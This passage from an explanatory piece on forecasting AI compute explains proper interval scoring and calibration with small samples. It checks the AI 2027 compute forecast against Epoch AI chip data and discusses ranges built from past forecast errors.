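The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, and it makes the score "proper", meaning that forecasters do best by giving the range they really believe. Raising the top of a range by one unit always adds one point for width, but removes 20 points if the outcome is still higher. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of an outcome above the top is more than 1 in 20, so the best place for the top is the true 95th percentile.

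It makes sense to score compute forecasts on a log scale, because a factor-of-two error matters about equally at 10 million H100e and at 100 million. The width of a range is then ln(top ÷ bottom). The table shows scores for two ranges from the running example, the simulation's original 41 to 104 million H100e and the final 30 to 150 million.

| Nvidia's 2028 shipments, million H100e | Score of 41–104 | Score of 30–150 |
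| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 130 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 14.0 | 7.4 |

If shipments are 130 million, roughly what the plain growth trend implies, the narrow range scores ln(104 ÷ 41) + 20 × ln(130 ÷ 104), or 5.4. The wide range scores 0.7 points worse than the narrow one if shipments are 65 million and 3.8 points better if they are 130 million. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the wide range would be better whenever the chance of 130 million was above about 15%.

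A single percentile, such as the median, has its own proper score, the pinball loss. For percentile *p*, written as a fraction, it is

*p* × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher

(1 − *p*) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

The pinball loss for a median forecast is half the size of the error. For a 95th-percentile forecast, the loss is 19 times as large when the outcome is one unit above the forecast as when it is one unit below.

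### How little ten forecasts prove

Suppose a forecaster publishes ten independent 90% ranges, all of them correct. The chance of three or more misses is

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) = 7%

Three misses in ten are therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. Two or fewer misses are also weak evidence that the ranges are well calibrated, because a forecaster whose ranges cover only 70% of outcomes still has a 38% chance of missing that few.

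Fifty independent ranges are much more informative. Ten or more misses would occur only about 2% of the time if the true coverage were 90%, but 96% of the time if it were 70%.

Compute forecasters rarely have fifty independent cases. Someone who applies one growth rate to 2025, 2026 and 2027 has made three forecasts, but they are closer to one test than to three, because if the rate is too low, all three will probably be too low.

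### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a detailed forecast that is now old enough to check. It supplied the estimates of the world's AI chips for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025.

Dean forecast growth of about 2.2× a year by multiplying two rates. Chip efficiency, meaning computing speed per unit of chip area, would grow 1.35× a year, in line with its historical trend. Production, measured in chip area, would grow 1.65× a year. Suppliers of packaging and high-bandwidth memory planned to expand by about 1.6× a year, but Dean expected them to beat their plans and double raw capacity each year. Dean then divided that growth by 1.2 to get the production rate, because newer chips are harder to make.

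| Dean's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency of the average chip (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Compute made, H100e | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at the end of the year, H100e | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

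The 2027 efficiency figure is above the trend because Dean expected AI to help design specialised chips by then.

These are single figures without ranges, so nobody can measure their coverage. We can still measure how far each one was from the outcome, and whether the parts were as accurate as the total.

### Matching the definitions

The forecast's unit matches Epoch AI's, at least for the H100. Dean uses total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Multiplying Epoch AI's 8-bit rating for the H100 by 8 gives about 15,800, which is Dean's TPP for the chip.

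The units can differ for newer chips. A Rubin is worth 8.4 H100e by its 8-bit rating, but would be worth 12.7 H100e by TPP at its headline 4-bit speed of 50 petaflops. The difference hardly matters for 2025, when no Rubins had shipped, but it could matter a lot when someone scores the 2027 figure.

The choice between chips sold and chips running matters more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Of those, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Dean's 18 million is 10% too low compared with chips sold, and either 12% or 50% too high compared with chips running.

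The forecast's score also depends on the date of the estimate it is checked against. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, using data that did not yet cover all of the last quarter. Someone who scored the forecast that month might have called it too high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a figure of roughly 20 million for late 2025, but that is a count of individual chips of all kinds, from small TPUs to Blackwells, and it matches the 20 million H100e only by coincidence.

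Dean's stock includes about 2 million H100e from before 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly figures start in 2022 and include only 0.3 million for that year. But Epoch AI also counts some chips that are too slow for Dean's definition, such as the H20 and Google's TPU v5e. In the quarterly figures, these chips account for only about 0.9 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025.

### Did the errors cancel?

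The next table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's data. The figures for the end of 2026 are projections that assume the stock grows 2.6× during the year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November for total compute capacity.

| Quantity | Dean | Epoch AI | Dean's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million sold | 23% too high |
| Same, without chips from before 2023 | 6.5 million | 6.6 million sold | 2% too low |
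| Growth in efficiency, 2025 | 1.35× | 1.41× (Nvidia only) | 4% too low |
| Growth in production, 2025 | 1.65× | 2.03× (Nvidia only) | 19% too low |
| Compute shipped in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million | 16% too low |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold | 10% too low |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 52 million sold | 23% too low |

The two Nvidia rows compare the first three quarters of 2025 with the same quarters of 2024, using the quarterly dataset that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Each Hopper chip counts as one H100-sized die and each Blackwell chip as two. Nvidia's output rose from 2.6 million to 5.3 million H100-sized dies, and compute per die rose from 0.79 to 1.12 H100e.

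Dean's forecast was 16% too low for 2025 shipments and 10% too low for the total stock, and the shipments error is the better measure of its accuracy. In the stock forecast, a starting stock that was 23% too high partly offset a growth rate for 2025 that was 27% too low. But most of the difference in starting stock comes from the old chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Without them, the two estimates for the end of 2024 are almost identical. Dean's growth rates for efficiency and production were both too low, so those errors compounded.

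In the forecast for OpenAI, which Dean used as the model for a leading AI company, a high starting estimate partly offset a low growth rate. Dean put OpenAI's compute at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and expected a leading company's compute to grow 3.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, which is growth of 4.4×. If growth was steady, OpenAI's average for 2025 would be about 0.9 million H100e, close to the forecast of 1 million, so checking only that average would miss the error in the growth rate.

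Dean's forecast was also less accurate about what would limit supply than about the total. Dean considered a shortage of processor wafers very unlikely through 2027, but SemiAnalysis found that TSMC's most advanced wafers were one of the main limits in 2026.

The power forecast was further off than the compute forecast, which was within about 10% when measured in H100e. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, but a later estimate puts their capacity at the start of 2026 at about 30 GW, about twice the forecast.

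### Scoring the Rubin figure

Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 6 petaflops, with 16-bit numbers. Dean started from the B200's 2.5 petaflops and allowed for 1.2× more chip area, a 1.7× gain from TSMC's newer process and 1.1× from other improvements. Those factors multiply to about 2.2, slightly less than the 2.4 Dean used.

Dean's forecast is best compared with the 16-bit figure in Nvidia's datasheet, because comparing it with the better-known 4-bit and 8-bit figures can be misleading. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit. If Rubin kept that ratio, Dean's figure would correspond to 12 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. The rack rating that Nvidia announced in 2025 implies 16.7 petaflops per GPU, so the forecast would be 28% too low. But chip designers can speed up 8-bit arithmetic more than 16-bit, so the same forecast could be too low for 8-bit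 work and too high for 16-bit work.

Dean noted that the forecast did not yet use Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap. For 8-bit arithmetic, the roadmap would have been a better guide than this extrapolation, because Rubin's headline compute ratings barely changed before launch. Discounting the announced figure on the assumption that chipmakers exaggerate would have made the forecast less accurate.

### A lower forecast for 2030

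The AI Futures Project has since lowered its longer-term forecast. It now expects 300 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030, 31% less than the 435 GW it estimated in 2025. The new figure comes from an early version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about European AI policy, and the 2025 figure comes from a later version.

The later version expects the supply of lithography machines to slow growth from around 2.2× a year to 1.25× by 2031. Dean had anticipated part of this in 2025, warning that wafer supply could slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25× a year after 2027.

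The cut looks smaller when the two totals are expressed as annual growth rates. Starting from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, compute would have to grow 1.71× a year to reach 435 GW by the end of 2030 and 1.58× a year to reach 300 GW.

The revision shows that a forecaster can underestimate the next two years and still have reason to lower the forecast for the end of the decade. Correcting a long-range forecast for short-range errors may therefore move it in the wrong direction. The revision can't show that the 2025 forecast for 2030 was too high, because it is another forecast, not an outcome.

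### How products can be late and totals too low

Dean's low figures for 2025 and 2026 fit a wider pattern. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most had been too low. For example, expert forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

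Analysts have also repeatedly raised their estimates of Nvidia's revenue, and even Nvidia's own early figure now looks low. In 2025, Colette Kress said the company could see $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue across 2025 and 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. Nvidia's total revenue is on course for about $420 billion in fiscal 2027, mostly from those two generations, so the two-year total will probably be well above $500 billion.

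Yet three of Nvidia's five dated generations arrived late. Total compute can still exceed forecasts when new chips are late, because older chips can fill part of the gap, as Hopper seems to have done in 2024. The total also depends more on how many chips suppliers can make and customers can afford than on when a new generation arrives. The forecasts that turned out too low had mostly underestimated demand and how quickly suppliers would respond to it.

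A haircut for delays can make a forecast less accurate if chip volume is higher than expected. In an invented example, a forecaster expects shipments of 100 units. A delay removes 10% of the compute, but chip volume is 30% higher than expected, so the outcome is 100 × 0.9 × 1.3 = 117. The original forecast was about 15% too low. A general 10% haircut would have lowered it to 90, which is 23% too low, even though the forecaster was right about the delay.

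The discount therefore belongs on the date of the late product, inside a model that also estimates volume. The record does not support a further cut to the total. The only general adjustment in the running example is the weight given to the growth trend, which raises the median.

Adding a large premium because past totals were too low would be just as risky. Most of these misses come from one boom in demand, so they should count as far fewer independent cases. Epoch AI found that growth in new compute has slowed since 2023. If customers' budgets stop growing before 2028, the same forecasters could all be too high.

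### Ranges built from past errors

A forecaster can also take a range directly from the errors of past forecasts. This method is common in energy forecasting, where agencies and grid operators can compare many years of projections with actual demand. The forecaster collects old forecasts made equally far ahead and divides each outcome by its forecast. Multiplying the new median by the 5th and 95th percentiles of those ratios gives a 90% range.

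In an invented example, 19 forecasts made two years ahead have ratios of actual to forecast compute from 0.7 to 1.8. With 19 cases, the smallest and largest ratios mark the 5th and 95th percentiles. A new two-year forecast with a median of 75 million H100e then has a 90% range of about 53 to 135 million. If the median ratio is well above 1, the forecaster can also raise the median forecast.

A range based on past forecast errors reflects past problems that nobody thought to put in a model, but it assumes the future will be about as surprising as the past. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, show how that assumption can fail. They used records from 2021 to forecast the power use of a university computing cluster with 448 GPUs.

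Their forecasting models learned from data for March to June, and the researchers tested them on August and September. In mid-May, the average number of GPUs in use had risen from about 250 to 350, so most of the training data came from a quieter period. One model used LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. Its 90% ranges became less reliable as it looked further ahead:

| Forecast horizon | Coverage of nominal 90% ranges | After correction |
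| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| 4 hours | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| 24 hours | 63.4% | 87.3% |

To correct each percentile of the model's forecast, the researchers subtract the forecast value from the outcome over the previous 14 days, using only periods when the cluster was in a similar state. They then add the matching percentile of those differences to the new forecast. If outcomes have exceeded the forecast 95th percentile more than 5% of the time, the 95th percentile of the differences is positive, so the top of the range moves up.

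The correction improved the day-ahead interval score from 25.9 to 20.7. But it worsened the score of a better model, a neural network that took the previous 24 hours into account, from 18.6 to 20.2. That model's ranges already covered 87.6% of outcomes at the same horizon, and the correction widened them from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts while barely changing coverage. Forecasters should therefore check that their ranges are too narrow before widening them.

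The same study shows why forecasts for separate periods should not count as independent cases. Errors in neighbouring hours had a correlation of 0.90 in the neural network's day-ahead forecasts. When the researchers simulated each hour independently, the simulated load fluctuated far more than the real one, and a grid operator who relied on the simulation would have bought too much reserve power. Preserving the pattern of past errors cut the cost of reserves by 7.4–10.6%.

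Compute forecasters can't copy the correction directly. Yao and colleagues could issue a new day-ahead forecast every hour and score it the next day, but a two-year forecast of chip shipments takes two years to score. The growth of AI since 2023 has also been a much larger change than a busier summer at one cluster, so errors from 2019 to 2022 would be little help in estimating how wrong a forecast for 2028 could be.

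Shorter forecasts can build up a record faster. Someone who predicts next quarter's shipments for each of the five large chipmakers that Epoch AI tracks will have 20 scored ranges after a year. By the end of 2027, those scores could show whether the forecaster's ranges for volume are far too narrow, with a year left to widen the forecast for 2028. The 20 cases would not be independent, however, and they would reveal little about a launch two years away.
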